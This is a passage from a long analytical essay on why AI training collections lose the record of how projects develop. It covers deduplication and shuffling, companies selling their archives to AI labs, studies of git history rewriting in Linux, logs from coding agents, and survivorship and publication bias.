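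However, much of that text is repetition. In each sample, the model receives the commit message, the project's README file (its introductory page), a list of its folders, and the five existing files that best match the message by keyword, and must predict which files the programmer changed and how. A README of 500 tokens that appears in all 530 samples takes up 265,000 tokens, more than a third of the project's total.

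The sample leaves out the earlier commits, the pull request discussion, any test results that prompted the change, and whatever happened afterwards. It also puts the commit message first, although programmers usually write it after making the change, so the model starts with the decision and only has to produce the code. If a commit to the storage program has the message "remove bulk import, not enough time before release", the model practices removing a feature cleanly, but not noticing in month four that time is short and choosing what to give up.

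A developer could instead put the samples from each project's commits in date order and have the model predict each commit message, so that it would have to guess what the team would do next. The data for this exists, although programmers often tidy a commit history before they publish it.

The collection's rules for choosing projects also exclude many failures. A project abandoned after two months fails the 100-day rule, and one that never attracted users fails the 100-star rule. This is survivorship bias, the distortion that arises when successes are kept on record and failures are not. The collection has 100 billion tokens on which a model can be corrected, but they come from only 140,000 projects. Nearly all of those projects succeeded, so a model can't learn from them which early choices predict failure.

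### How preparation takes a project apart

Even if the storage team had published everything, including the chat messages and every version of the design document, the usual preparation of a training collection would still break up the record in three stages.

The first is removing duplicates. Web pages and code files exist in many copies, and training on the repeats is wasteful. *Seed-Coder* describes a typical method, which deletes exact copies and then finds near-copies with MinHash, a technique that estimates how much two texts overlap from small samples of each. Ten successive versions of a design document overlap almost completely, so such a filter may keep only one and lose the differences that show a change of plan. The team also discarded every file with a syntax error (code that breaks the rules of its programming language), which unfinished work often contains. Together, these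 steps cut the raw volume by about 98 percent.

The same team also filtered code by quality. It had an existing language model score 222,066 code files from 0 to 10, trained a much smaller model to imitate the scores, and removed roughly the lowest-scoring tenth of all files. One reason for a lower score was a large block of commented-out code, which a programmer has switched off but left in place, often after abandoning an attempt. A similar filter for web pages at first gave high scores to shopping sites and documentation, because of their regular layout, and low scores to forums where people discuss problems. The team noticed this bias and set out to correct it. Other developers may have missed such a bias or chosen not to correct it.

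In the second stage, the developer joins documents end to end, with a marker between them, and cuts the result into pieces the length of the model's context window, which is the fixed number of tokens it reads at a time during training. Lozhkov and colleagues trained StarCoder2 first with a window of about 4,000 tokens and then with one of 16,000. A project of 700,000 tokens becomes about 170 pieces with the first window and 43 with the second.

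The third is shuffling, in which the developer mixes the pieces at random because training works best when each batch of text is varied. A collection of 900 billion tokens contains more than 200 million pieces of 4,000 tokens, so two pieces of the storage program would typically have tens of millions of unrelated pieces between them.

The model retains something from both pieces, since each adjusts the same parameters, but it never has to use one to predict the other. It might train on the early design document, which describes a feature, and much later on the final code, which lacks it. Nothing in the training rewards it for working out that somebody dropped the feature in between. The model may therefore lose little information overall but much of the practice in making such inferences.

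Larger context windows partly solve this. A model that reads a million tokens at once could take in the whole project, if someone had assembled it in order. *Seed-Coder* moves toward this by adding whole projects, with their files in place, to its second phase of pretraining, along with commits and specially chosen long documents. This links a project's files to one another, but only as they stood at one moment. Connecting a project's successive versions takes deliberate work on material that is often incomplete, which is one reason some model developers generate long documents artificially instead.

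### The trade in the archives of closed companies

Most of the process information missing from open collections is private, and in 2026 AI developers bought it on a noticeable scale. That April, Forbes reported that cielo24, a company that transcribed and captioned recordings, had sold thirteen years of chat messages, task records and emails as AI training data when it closed. It made the sale through SimpleClosure, a firm that helps other firms shut down. According to the extract in beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*, cielo24 received "hundreds of thousands of dollars", which its chief executive, Shanna Johnson, said helped to pay its last bills.

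That was at the high end; Gizmodo, summarising the same report, put the payments at up to $100,000 for most sellers. According to *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026), SimpleClosure's sales platform, Asset Hub, had handled more than 150 deals by October, and the company expected to return more than $10 million to startups by the end of the year. That suggests an average of tens of thousands of dollars per deal. Almost half of SimpleClosure's customers now sell code or data when they close.

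Buyers also approach companies that are still doing well. *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), from the Chinese financial news agency 财联社, reports that Mercor, which supplies AI laboratories with training data, offered the startup Warmly up to $300,000 for its internal records. The offer came eight days after Warmly's agreed takeover was announced. Warmly's founder refused this and several similar offers. The agency also reports that Protege, which helps companies judge whether they can sell their internal data, had handled at least $100 million in deals so far in 2026, against about $30 million in the same months of 2025.

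The largest known purchase is of Spirit Airlines' records. Bomey (2026) reported in August, in *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents*, that Google had won them in a bankruptcy auction, beating a $7.5 million bid from Mercor.

| Seller | Records | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Keelan Miskell's cryptocurrency startup | Code | About $25,000 |
| The same startup | Chats, documents and designs | Probably about $15,000 |
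| cielo24 | Thirteen years of chats, tasks and emails | "Hundreds of thousands of dollars" |
| Warmly (refused) | Chats, code history, tasks, files and meeting transcripts | Up to $300,000 |
| Spirit Airlines | Emails, chats, documents, databases and code | $10 million |

Court filings give different sizes for the Spirit archive. The August figures were about 100 million emails and 500 million chat messages. SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026) describes a November filing that lists 1.9 billion emails, 664 million chat items, 91 million files and 30 million lines of code. On the larger count, Google is paying about 0.4 cents a message. If the average message has 40 tokens, the messages total about 100 billion tokens, as many as the commits of all 140,000 projects in Seed-Coder. The useful amount would be much smaller, because an email to a thousand employees may appear a thousand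 times and every reply may quote the messages before it.

The buyers' explanations are consistent with one another. The chief executive of Protege told reporters that AI laboratories have more or less scraped the whole internet and now need records of real interactions between people. The agency that quoted this gives an example. An employee reports in a support ticket that they cannot log in to a website, engineers discuss the cause in chat, an email gives the solution, and the code history contains the fix. Each document is nearly useless alone, but together they show, in order, how a team found and solved a problem. This account would pass all three tests for a record, which public web accounts of the same events would usually fail.

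However, the example probably lasted a day or two. Neither Google nor the data companies have mentioned projects that last for months, and buyers may mainly want models that handle office tasks of an hour or a day. A thirteen-year archive certainly contains long projects, but a buyer would have to find them, link their parts across several programs, and work out which decisions mattered.

Prices don't show that buyers value process information above finished work, either. Miskell's code sold for more than the chats and documents from two and a half years of work on it. SmarterArticles reports that Google has invited some Android developers to sell their apps' code and archived projects. Private code and private chat are both scarce, and a buyer may simply want more text of a kind its rivals lack. Nick Heiner, who builds practice environments at the data company Surge AI, says that if one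 company's conversations are varied and deep, its chat history can be worth more than another company's chats, emails and calendars.

The purchases also don't show that the records work. *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* notes that no company has released tests that compare training on them with the alternatives. Companies of this size can afford to spend $10 million without knowing whether the records will help. SpaceX, which has discussed buying the records of struggling or bankrupt startups, had recently announced a $15.8 billion commitment to AI, according to *Elon Musk Reportedly Seeking Customer Data From Dead Startups to Train AI* (Yildirim, 2026).

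Unlike public collections, archives sold by closed companies come almost entirely from businesses that failed, so they include what people wrote in the months when a plan was going wrong. Together with histories of successful projects, they could supply the missing comparison between failure and success. But most of these companies were small startups with too little money, so the lessons may not apply to projects such as a hospital or a bridge.

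Privacy rules remove part of the record before a buyer receives it. The Spirit sale drew a lawsuit from the flight attendants' union and criticism from 121 members of Congress. *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google* (Smalley, 2026) reports that a judge approved the sale on 17 November, after Google agreed to leave out medical data, drug and alcohol tests, identity documents, and safety and disciplinary records. An independent assessor must also check that the remaining data doesn't identify anyone. These protections are reasonable, but they remove the safety records, in which an airline writes down what went wrong and why.

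Removing names can also make it harder to connect what one person did in different conversations. A reader can still follow who promised what to whom if a program replaces each name with its own invented name throughout the archive. But if the program numbers participants separately in each conversation, as Lozhkov and colleagues did with GitHub issues, nobody can tell that the engineer who warned about a design in March is the one who repaired it in June.

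### Archives as places to practise

Developers also use these archives to build simulated workplaces, which the industry calls reinforcement-learning gyms. They set up working copies of a company's programs, such as its email, chat and calendars, and fill them with records from the archive. An AI agent then receives a task, acts in these programs, and gets a score. In the login example, the agent would start with the ticket and the faulty website, and a test would check whether the employee could log in at the end. The archive supplies the setting, the task and a known solution, and the agent doesn't have to read the original engineers' messages.

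The company micro1 sells a gym of this kind called Roots, which simulates a holding company where agents practise financial work and manage complicated calendars. Its chief executive, Ali Ansari, told Forbes that testing models accurately requires the disorder of real workplaces. This suggests that at least some of the demand is for realistic tests, and that records can be worth buying even if they don't contain good reasoning. Futurism's *Whale Fall* cites a report that Anthropic was considering spending $1 billion on gyms in 2026, a hundred times what Google bid for Spirit's archive. Much of that would presumably pay for building environments rather than records.

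For long-horizon tasks, a gym has the advantage over text that it can skip the waiting. A simulated customer can answer in a second, so an agent could work through months of a project in a few hours or days. But the archive contains only the reactions to what the company did. If an agent running the storage project chose the sorted layout, the gym could still measure how fast the program saved records by running the code, but it couldn't look up how the likely customer would have responded to slower saving. Another model would have to invent the response, and the final score would then partly measure how well the agent got favorable responses from that model.

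### Recording employees at work

Some large companies are collecting records from their own staff. In April 2026 Meta told its US employees that it would install software on their work computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots for AI training, according to Roytburg (2026), who cites Reuters. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* calls the programme the Model Capability Initiative.

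This kind of recording preserves steps that nobody thought worth writing down. If the storage team had worked under such a system, it would have captured all three weeks of work on the failed index, including the moment the programmer deleted it, but not the phone call about the layout or what the programmer was thinking. Clicks and screenshots seem best suited to teaching a model to operate office software, where a whole task takes minutes. Reconstructing a project would require connecting months of recordings from several people, and neither account indicates that Meta plans to do so.

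*How Microsoft, Meta, xAI Get AI Training Data From Their Employees* (Holmes and Mann) reports that Microsoft's leaders think they can build better coding models from the private code that its roughly 100,000 engineers have written and continue to write. Elon Musk told SpaceX's staff that the company would train its Grok model on "the sum total of all SpaceX information", including employees' data, according to Tech Brew. SpaceX's files presumably cover rocket programmes that took years, including their failed tests, so they may contain some of the longest well-documented projects that any AI developer owns. If the files don't give the reason for something, SpaceX can also ask the engineers who still work there. Google will have much less chance to do that with Spirit's archive, because the airline's employees have left and their names will be missing from the data.

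## Studies of code histories and the steps they keep

Programmers usually tidy public code histories before publishing them, whereas the chat archives that companies sell contain messages much as employees sent them. Commits make up only a few percent of the open training collections, but they are probably the largest public record that shows the steps of a project in order, so it matters how much of the work they keep.

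### How a change reaches the official history

Many projects record their history with git. *The Promises and Perils of Mining Git*, a 2009 paper by Bird, Rigby and colleagues, explains how it differs from older systems, which sent each commit straight to a central server where everyone on the project could see it. With git, each programmer has a repository, which is a full copy of the project and its history. New commits stay in that copy until the programmer sends them to a public repository, emails them, or lets a colleague fetch them. The team agrees to treat one repository as official.

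The delay between saving and sharing gives the programmer a chance to rewrite the commits. Git's tool for this is rebasing, which can reorder commits, delete some of them, or combine several into one. Suppose one member of the storage team spends a week on the guarantee against power cuts and saves six commits:

1. Write each record to disk at once
2. Add a speed test
3. Too slow, go back
4. Write records to disk in batches
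5. Fix test
6. Fix typo

Suppose a programmer combines several commits into one before publishing, with the message "Keep records safe in a power cut". The official history then contains the code that writes records in batches and the speed test, but not the simpler design that the programmer tried first and found too slow. Someone who later wonders why the program doesn't write each record immediately would have to repeat the experiment.

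Programmers have good reason to combine commits, since a reviewer can read one coherent change faster than six partial ones. Many projects restrict rebasing, but Bird and colleagues note that programmers often use it to clean up their commits before a colleague fetches them. They warn that the history in an official repository may therefore not reflect what happened.

Rejected work can vanish completely, because a programmer may put a proposed change on a separate branch for review and delete the branch if the reviewers turn it down. Bird and colleagues had at first expected to see much of the review process in git histories, but they had more success with the projects' mailing lists.

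Git also keeps a log on each programmer's machine of every rebase and every switch between branches. Cloning the repository doesn't copy this log, and one of git's clean-up commands can delete entries from it. A company could collect these logs from its staff and recover some of the steps that rebasing hides, but outsiders can't.

### A year of watching Linux

In *Continuously Mining Distributed Version Control Systems*, German, Adams and Hassan followed public repositories of the Linux kernel other than Torvalds's official one, to measure what the official history leaves out. Thousands of programmers from more than a thousand companies have contributed to the kernel, which is the core of the operating system, and many keep public repositories of their own.

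Their program visited every repository on its list every three hours and recorded which commits had appeared or disappeared. It started in November 2011 with 193 repositories. The researchers found more repositories by tracing the origin of commits whose committer did not own the repository where they appeared. By the end of 2012 the program was visiting 530 repositories, of which 479 had gained at least one commit that year.

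Rebasing gives a commit a new identifier even if its code change stays the same, so the researchers also computed a fingerprint of each change, ignoring line numbers. Two commits with the same fingerprint contain the same change.

| Linux in 2012 | All public repositories | Official repository | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | 533,513 | 64,029 | 8.3 |
| Distinct changes | 135,352 | 58,355 | 2.3 |
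| Authors | 4,575 | 2,883 | 1.6 |
| Committers | 1,058 | 245 | 4.3 |

An author writes a change, and a committer, often a different person, saves it into a repository. Only 43 percent of the distinct changes reached the official history, and 77 percent of the committers did not appear in it.

The ratio of 8.3 overstates the loss because each rebase of a change creates another commit. A change appears in 3.6 commits on average, although 55 percent of changes appear in only one. The ratio of 2.3 is a better guide, but it includes work that nobody meant for the official version. Companies such as Google and the makers of Ubuntu keep adapted versions of Linux for their own products. German and colleagues list the eleven most active repositories that sent 5 percent or less of their changes to Torvalds, and all eleven hold either adapted versions or old releases that still receive repairs. Together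 they produced about 182,000 commits, a third of the total, and about 19,900 distinct changes. Of those changes, 232 reached the official history, so these repositories account for about a quarter of the 77,000 changes that never reached it.

That leaves about 57,000 missing changes, roughly one for each accepted change. Only 931 of them arrived in the following year, so very few were simply late. Some were experiments, some belonged to smaller adapted versions, and some were proposals that a maintainer had turned down. German and colleagues think it very likely that many were earlier drafts of changes that did arrive, though they did not match drafts to final versions. They treat this as a weakness, because counting such drafts as missing makes the official history look less complete than it is. For a model learning how people work, however, the drafts would be the most valuable part, since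 the difference between a draft and the accepted version is a correction.

About 38 percent of the commits in the official history were duplicates of an earlier commit with the same change, and the median duplicate was dated 14 days after the original. Almost a quarter had a different message. On thirteen occasions in 2012, a programmer appeared to commit more than a hundred changes within a minute, because git had replayed them automatically. Using these dates to estimate how long each step took would often give the wrong answer.

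Official dates also don't show how long changes waited. The median new feature took 34 days to reach Torvalds from its author and passed through five repositories, while the median bug fix took 7.5 days and passed through two. Programmers wrote code at a steady rate all year, but Torvalds accepts new features only in the two weeks after each release, so most changes arrived in bursts.

The study also missed a lot of work. Some companies keep their Linux repositories behind firewalls, and the researchers knew the addresses of several that they could not reach. A typical change starts on its author's own computer, goes to a mailing list for review, and enters a public repository only when a maintainer accepts it. The 533,513 commits therefore exclude proposals that reviewers rejected on the list, as well as the drafts written along the way. The mailing list does contain the proposals and the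 replies to them, so combining it with the code history would come much closer to a full record of work on Linux than either does alone.

Linux is an extreme case. German and colleagues point out that a few people who share one central repository may lose little or nothing between their public repositories. The storage team might work this way, in which case its losses would occur on its programmers' laptops, where this method can't detect them.

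### Rewriting after publication

Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues, in *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories*, looked for projects that changed their history after making it public. They used Software Heritage, the archive that BigCode drew on for StarCoder2. The archive visits repositories repeatedly and keeps what it finds, even if the project later removes it. The researchers compared successive visits to 111 million git repositories and counted a repository as altered if a commit present on one visit was missing on the next. They found 1,218,547 altered repositories, or 1.1 percent.

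The paper's abstract gives a total of 8.7 million rewritten histories, while its text gives 12.5 billion alterations. The smaller number matches the paper's count of commits that somebody changed directly. The larger one presumably includes all the later commits that build on them, since changing a commit gives each of those a new identifier. The smaller number is more useful here. In 77 percent of those 8.7 million cases the files had changed, in 13 percent only details such as the date or the message had, and in the other 10 percent the commit had moved to a different branch.

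Pull-request branches accounted for 38 percent of the alterations, main branches for 11 percent, and branches run by a popular bot that updates a project's dependencies for 10 percent. Programmers often revise a pull request and then combine its commits into one before the project accepts it. If the archive visited before and after these changes, it holds both the draft and the revision. The archive could hold millions of such pairs, but a collection that keeps only the latest state of each project, as BigCode's code collection did, discards the drafts. Many of the pairs would also be dull, because the files that changed most often were lists of dependencies and build settings, so a large share probably show a bot replacing one version number with another.

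The 1.1 percent is a minimum, and it leaves out the most common kind of rewriting. *Pro Git*, a standard handbook, recommends tidying commits before sharing them. When programmers do this, no public commit disappears, so the archive has nothing to detect. The archive also misses branches created and rewritten between two visits, and it counts several rewrites between visits as one. The undercount can be large. Nearly two in five commits in the official Linux history were duplicates of earlier ones, and Torvalds did not have to remove anything from the official repository for this to happen.

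Altered histories were more common among popular projects, appearing in about 3.3 percent of GitHub projects with a thousand or more stars and 0.3 percent of those with at most one. Busy projects have more reviewers who ask for revisions, but the archive may also visit them more often and so detect more changes. Developers who select projects by stars, as Seed-Coder's did, are choosing from the groups where altered histories were found most often.

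### Reasons in commit messages

A code history that leaves out false starts can still explain why the final version is as it is. *Rationale Dataset and Analysis for the Commit Messages of the Linux Kernel* (Dhaouadi, Oakes and Famelis, 2024) examines the messages of 366 commits, written between 2005 and 2022, to the file that controls which program Linux shuts down when a computer runs out of memory. Three readers labelled each of 2,234 sentences as a decision, a reason, a supporting fact, or a combination of these.

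They found at least one reason in 98.9 percent of the commits, and on average about 60 percent of the sentences in a message contained one. In one commit, a programmer gave this component its own limit on how often it could write to the kernel's log. The programmer explained in the message that all parts of the kernel had shared one limit, so another part that flooded the log could keep this component from recording what it had done.

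Several features of the study push the figure up:

- The readers counted words such as "fix" and "cleanup" as reasons.
- When the readers disagreed, the researchers kept every label that any of them had given. Agreement was weaker for reasons than for decisions or supporting facts.
- The researchers chose this component because they expected its messages to explain decisions well, and the kernel's guidelines ask programmers to do so.
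- All of the commits had passed review. A change with a poor explanation may never have been accepted.

The labels also had no category for options the programmer had considered and rejected, or for failed attempts. The study therefore shows that nearly every message in this component gives some reason for the change, but not how many mention an alternative. "Write records to disk in batches for speed" would count as a reason, even though a reader couldn't tell from it whether anyone had tried writing them one at a time.

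The same group later trained a program on these labels and ran it on four other parts of the kernel. *CoMRAT* (Dhaouadi, Oakes and Famelis, 2025) reports that between 85 and 94 percent of the commits there contained a reason. The program learned from the first study's labels, so it is presumably just as generous in what it counts as a reason. *CoMRAT* also notes that the two earlier groups to judge whether commit messages explain what changed and why had looked at only five open-source projects.

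Across GitHub as a whole, commit messages seem to be much worse. Zi, Wu and colleagues (2025) write in *AgentPack* that many programmers describe their changes very cryptically. They cite an earlier project that started with 4 terabytes of commits and kept only 2 gigabytes as good training data. The filters also removed commits for reasons other than their messages, so the size of that cut doesn't show what share of messages are good. But even among the 702,062 commits that passed, the median message was 43 characters long, the length of "Fix a crash when the config file is missing", while the average Linux message is about ten lines long.

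Sometimes the reason for a change is in a different commit. In the weeks before each Linux release, Torvalds accepts only bug fixes, yet German and colleagues found the word "fix" or "bug" in only about three in five of the messages from those weeks, compared with 88 percent of the merge commits. For example, three commits to the code that manages groups of disks described only what they did, such as making sure the program frees everything when it stops. The merge commit that brought them together into the official history mentioned a recently introduced deadlock, a fault in which parts of a program wait for each other forever. A training sample that pairs each commit with its own message would miss such an explanation, as would a study that leaves out merge commits, like the one of the memory component.

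### Between one commit and the next

Commits also omit the work that programmers never saved. Alaboudi and LaToza (2021), in *Edit-Run Behavior in Programming and Debugging*, studied this work using 28 hours of video from 11 professionals who livestreamed their work on open-source projects, from the Firefox web browser to a small habit-tracking app. An existing dataset listed 3,544 activities in the videos, such as editing a file, running the program or looking something up. The researchers grouped these into cycles, each starting when the programmer edits code and ending when the programmer runs it.

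There were 788 cycles, or about 28 an hour. Programmers went through an average of seven cycles, each about a minute long, to fix a defect. When writing new code, they completed an average of two cycles, each about three minutes long, before a defect appeared. Debugging took more than half of the total time. Cycles in which a programmer stopped to search other files or read documentation lasted about five minutes, compared with a minute and a half for the others.

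Alaboudi and LaToza did not compare the videos with the resulting commits, but a commit can contain only the state of the code when the programmer saves it. If someone introduces a defect, tries six wrong repairs and finds the right one within fifteen minutes, the history may show no sign of the defect. At 28 cycles an hour, a programmer who worked on the storage team's failed index for four hours a day over three weeks would have gone through about 1,700 cycles without leaving a trace of any of them.

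Most of these cycles would teach a model about debugging but little about running a project. However, a programmer relies on hundreds of them to judge that an index will never work and to decide to stop working on it. Someone who learns only from the official history sees neither this evidence nor the decision.

The videos are public, and the dataset lists the questions that programmers asked as they worked. But few people broadcast their work, and those who do may behave differently in front of an audience. None of the 11 was on screen for more than three hours and 40 minutes.

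### Logs from coding agents

Coding agents, AI programs that read, change and run code on request, are starting to fill this gap. An agent opens files and runs commands through software that can save each step, so keeping a record of its failed attempts takes almost no extra work.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects sessions from programmers who use Entire, a tool that saves conversations with coding agents on a separate branch of the project and links them to the resulting commits. By September 2026 the collection had almost 18,000 sessions from 707 public projects. They contain 229,000 messages from users and 2 million actions by agents, an average of about 13 messages and 110 actions per session. More than 6,600 sessions also include the agent's written reasoning.

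The researchers replayed the agents' edits from these logs in order and found that about 59 percent of the lines were still there when the programmer committed the code. Programmers had deleted about 30 percent, and the agents had replaced about 8 percent. In a sample of 100 deletions, the deleted code did not come back in any form in 92 cases. The commits alone would therefore omit about two in five of the lines that agents wrote, and would not show how people reacted to them.

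The logs show those reactions. Users of Claude Code, which accounts for about 69 percent of the sessions, interrupted it or objected to its work in about half of their messages, according to a language model's labels. In one example, the user points out that the agent has overlooked information that a service provides. In 15 percent of interruptions, the agent's last action was to present a plan, although presenting plans makes up only 0.1 percent of its actions. In these cases the user turned down an approach before any code existed, a kind of decision that commits almost never record.

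GitHub's own agent, Copilot, is another source of logs. When someone assigns an issue to Copilot, it opens a pull request, and GitHub shows its reasoning, commands and results on a public page. Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories*, gathered these pages for 7,581 pull requests from 1,602 projects with at least 100 stars each.

The projects merged 69 percent of these pull requests and closed the rest. Copilot's logs are therefore a partial exception to survivorship bias, because the failures remain public alongside the successes. SWE-chat preserves failures less reliably, because the log may never be published if a programmer abandons all of an agent's work and commits nothing.

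But the Copilot logs often lack the reason for a failure. Sohail and colleagues read 20 pull requests closely. In one, Copilot edited 14 files. The programmer closed the request without a comment and later solved the problem by editing two files. In another, the programmer sent nine rounds of corrections, closed the request, and assigned the same issue to Copilot again. The second attempt succeeded after six more rounds. The log records everything the agent did in both attempts, but not why the programmer thought starting over would work better than a tenth correction.

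AgentPack is much larger and much less detailed. Zi and colleagues collected it to train models to edit code. It contains 1.8 million changes that three agents (Claude Code, Cursor Agent and OpenAI's Codex) helped to write between April and early October 2025. It includes the code and description for each change, but not the session. The median description is 383 characters long, nine times the length of the older human-written messages. Some descriptions are informative, such as one explaining that an advertising service reports an account's status as a number where the program had expected a word. However, agents wrote the descriptions at the end of their work, so the descriptions can leave out false starts, as a person's tidy commit message does.

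| | SWE-chat | Copilot logs | AgentPack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Almost 18,000 sessions | 7,581 pull requests | 1.8 million changes |
| Shows the steps in between | Yes | Yes | No |
| Typical length | About 20 seconds per request | 19 minutes of agent time per pull request | Not recorded |
| Written by people | Requests, corrections and some of the code | The issue, feedback in 42 percent of cases, and some commits | Later edits, if any |
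| Includes abandoned work | Rarely | Yes | Some of Codex's proposals |

Most of the agent work in these logs is brief. In SWE-chat, the median response from Claude Code takes about 20 seconds, nine in ten take less than a minute and a half, and only one in a thousand lasts 55 minutes or more. A session of 13 messages might contain only a few minutes of agent work, or an hour or more if some responses are long. Copilot's median pull request takes 19 minutes of agent time, about 15 of them before any human feedback. People gave the agent no feedback in 58 percent of cases, and a median of two rounds in the rest.

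The part that people write is also getting smaller. Agents wrote 55 percent of the committed lines in SWE-chat. In 41 percent of sessions they wrote practically all of the code, and that share more than doubled between February and September 2026. People now write mostly requests, corrections and refusals. These take up little space beside 2 million agent actions, but they contain many of the choices about what to build and when to change course. About 18 percent of user messages ask the agent to explain existing code, which shows what a programmer needed to understand before making a change. Before agents, programmers usually did this reading silently.

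Following a project for months requires connecting many of its sessions. SWE-chat's links to commits make this possible, but the average project has only about 25 sessions. The main exception is Entire's own repository, which supplies close to 2,900 sessions, about 16 percent of the collection, over roughly eight months. It is probably the closest of the public records described here to a full account of a project as long as the storage program, although the conversations in which the company decided what to build are presumably elsewhere.

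## Comparisons of published accounts with what happened

Researchers have occasionally found a second record of work that also has a published account. In programming, a log on the programmer's laptop sometimes shows what was deleted before the code was shared, which the public code history omits. In other fields, the second record has been a funder's list of every experiment it paid for, a laboratory notebook, or a statement that a manager made before the outcome was known. Comparing the two records shows how much the published account omits and whether the omissions are random or favour success.

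### A warning sign in a thousand projects

Suppose that 1,000 companies each try to replace a working product with a completely new one, and that 20 percent of them succeed. Halfway through, the first big deadline is missed by 20 percent of the teams that later succeed and 70 percent of those that later fail.

| | Missed the deadline | Met the deadline | All projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 40 | 160 | 200 |
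| Failed | 560 | 240 | 800 |
| Chance of success | 6.7% | 40% | 20% |

If only the successful companies publish accounts, a reader will find 200 accounts. Forty of these mention a missed deadline, and all 40 end in success. The reader may well conclude that missing a deadline is a normal part of a bold project, although a company that misses one has a 6.7 percent chance of success, a third of its chance at the start.

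Reading the 200 accounts more carefully would not help, because the successful companies would have published the same accounts whatever share of the failed projects had missed the deadline. If only 5 percent of the failures had missed it, 40 of the 80 projects that did would have succeeded, and a missed deadline would be a sign of success.

Successes do teach which plans tend to win. Suppose half the companies choose the bold plan and the other half choose a plan that succeeds only 5 percent of the time. The bold plan then accounts for four in five of the published successes. A model that imitates them will choose the bold plan 80 percent of the time, which raises its chance of success from the companies' average of 12.5 percent to 17 percent. In general, if s is the chance that a plan succeeds, choosing plans as often as they appear among the winners gives an average success rate of

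E[s²] / E[s]

where E is the average over the plans that companies actually tried. This is never lower than E[s], the companies' own rate. The gain depends on how often people tried the better plan, however. If nine companies in ten had chosen the weaker plan, it would still supply 69 percent of the successes, and the imitator would still usually choose it.

Readers can't learn when to stop a project from published successes, because none of the successful teams stopped. Suppose the bold project takes six months and the deadline falls after three. If every team carries on to the end, the 1,000 projects take 6,000 months of work and produce 200 successes, or 30 months per success. If the 600 teams that miss the deadline give up and the other 400 continue, the total is 4,200 months for 160 successes, or about 26 months each. Continuing the 600 doubtful projects takes 45 months for each extra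 success, so those teams would do better to start new projects.

Fixing the reader's mistake takes surprisingly little information about failures. The odds of success after the sign are the odds before it, multiplied by how much more common the sign is among successes than among failures:

(0.2 / 0.8) × (0.2 / 0.7) = 1/14

Odds of 1 to 14 are a probability of 1 in 15, or 6.7 percent. Accounts of the successes give one of the numbers needed for this calculation, the 20 percent of successes that missed the deadline. The reader also needs the overall success rate and the share of failures that missed the deadline. Twenty accounts of failures would give a rough estimate of that share if the failures were typical.

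### Experiments that nobody wrote up

The published literature alone can't show how many failures are missing from it. *Understanding of researcher behavior is required to improve data reliability* describes an examination of 1,915 articles on markers that might predict how a cancer will develop. More than 90 percent reported a positive link, and fewer than 1.5 percent reported only negative results. Researchers may be good at choosing markers, or most of the negative results may have gone unpublished, and only a list of all the studies that researchers started could show which.

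*Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) used such a list, the archive of a US government programme called TESS. TESS runs survey experiments for social scientists, for example by showing different wordings of a question to different people. It uses large representative samples of American adults. It accepts only about a quarter of proposals, so even the experiments that were never published had passed expert review. The archive listed 249 studies from 2002 to 2012, and Franco and colleagues worked out what had happened to 221 of them. When they could find no trace of a study, they emailed its authors.

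About 60 percent of the studies with strong results, which supported most or all of the researchers' hypotheses, were published, compared with about half of those with mixed results and only 20 percent of those with null results, which supported few or none. Null results went unpublished mainly because researchers never wrote up 65 percent of them. Among the studies that they did write up, the strength of the results made no significant difference to publication.

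Twenty-six of the researchers who had dropped a null result explained why in detail. Fifteen thought that nobody would publish it, although some found it interesting. Nine had moved on to other work. The other two later published papers that supported their original hypotheses, using smaller samples of people who were easy to recruit. Readers of those two papers would not know that a larger and better experiment had found no effect.

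These rates can replace the assumption that only successes are published. If 60 percent of the successful companies and 20 percent of the failed ones had published accounts, readers would find 24 successes and 112 failures among the companies that missed the deadline. They would estimate these companies' chance of success at 18 percent instead of 6.7. For companies that met the deadline, they would estimate 67 percent instead of 40. Both estimates are much too high, but readers would still learn that missing the deadline is a bad sign. They can therefore learn a good deal from a modest number of published failures, provided that missing the deadline doesn't itself make a company less likely to publish.

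Franco and colleagues think that more results probably go unpublished in other social science, because the researchers they studied had worked hard to win a place in the programme and had more reason than most to publish. A survey experiment is also small and tidy, with a result that fits in a sentence. People who ran a failed six-month project would have more to tell but also more to be embarrassed about, so it is hard to say whether they would be more or less willing to describe it.

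There is also a case for leaving some results out. In *Why Selective Publication of Statistically Significant Results Can Be Effective*, de Winter and Happee (2013) simulated a field whose researchers publish only results that differ significantly from the combined estimate so far. Individual findings fluctuated and often failed to replicate, but the field needed fewer papers to reach an accurate estimate than if it had published everything. Under this rule, researchers can publish a null result when earlier papers have reported an effect, so it is more lenient than the TESS researchers' habits. The simulation also concerns only the estimation of a single number. Readers who want to know what researchers do after an experiment fails need a record of the failures.

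### Method details missing from cancer papers

Even a paper that reports a success may leave out much of how the researchers achieved it. From 2013 to 2020, the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology tried to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers. The team first tried to use each paper and its supplements to write a protocol, a set of instructions complete enough for another laboratory to follow. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports that the team could not finish any protocol without asking the original authors for more information.

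| Clarification needed | Experiments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% |
| Few points | 17 | 9% |
| Some | 77 | 40% |
| Moderate | 60 | 31% |
| Strong | 29 | 15% |
| Extreme | 10 | 5% |

The published description of an experiment in the second row might leave out the catalogue numbers of the chemicals and the density of the cells when the researchers treated them. The description of an experiment in the last row also left out how many cells the researchers injected into each mouse, how they injected them, and on which days they took measurements.

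Much of the missing information still existed. The original authors were very or extremely helpful for 41 percent of the experiments, and some tracked down former colleagues to answer questions. One group shared an additional test it had left out of its paper only because the journal limited the number of supplementary figures. For 32 percent of the experiments, the authors gave no help or did not reply. One author answered a request for details with "a standard procedure was used". The underlying data was publicly available for four of the 193 experiments, and the team never obtained any data for 68 percent of them.

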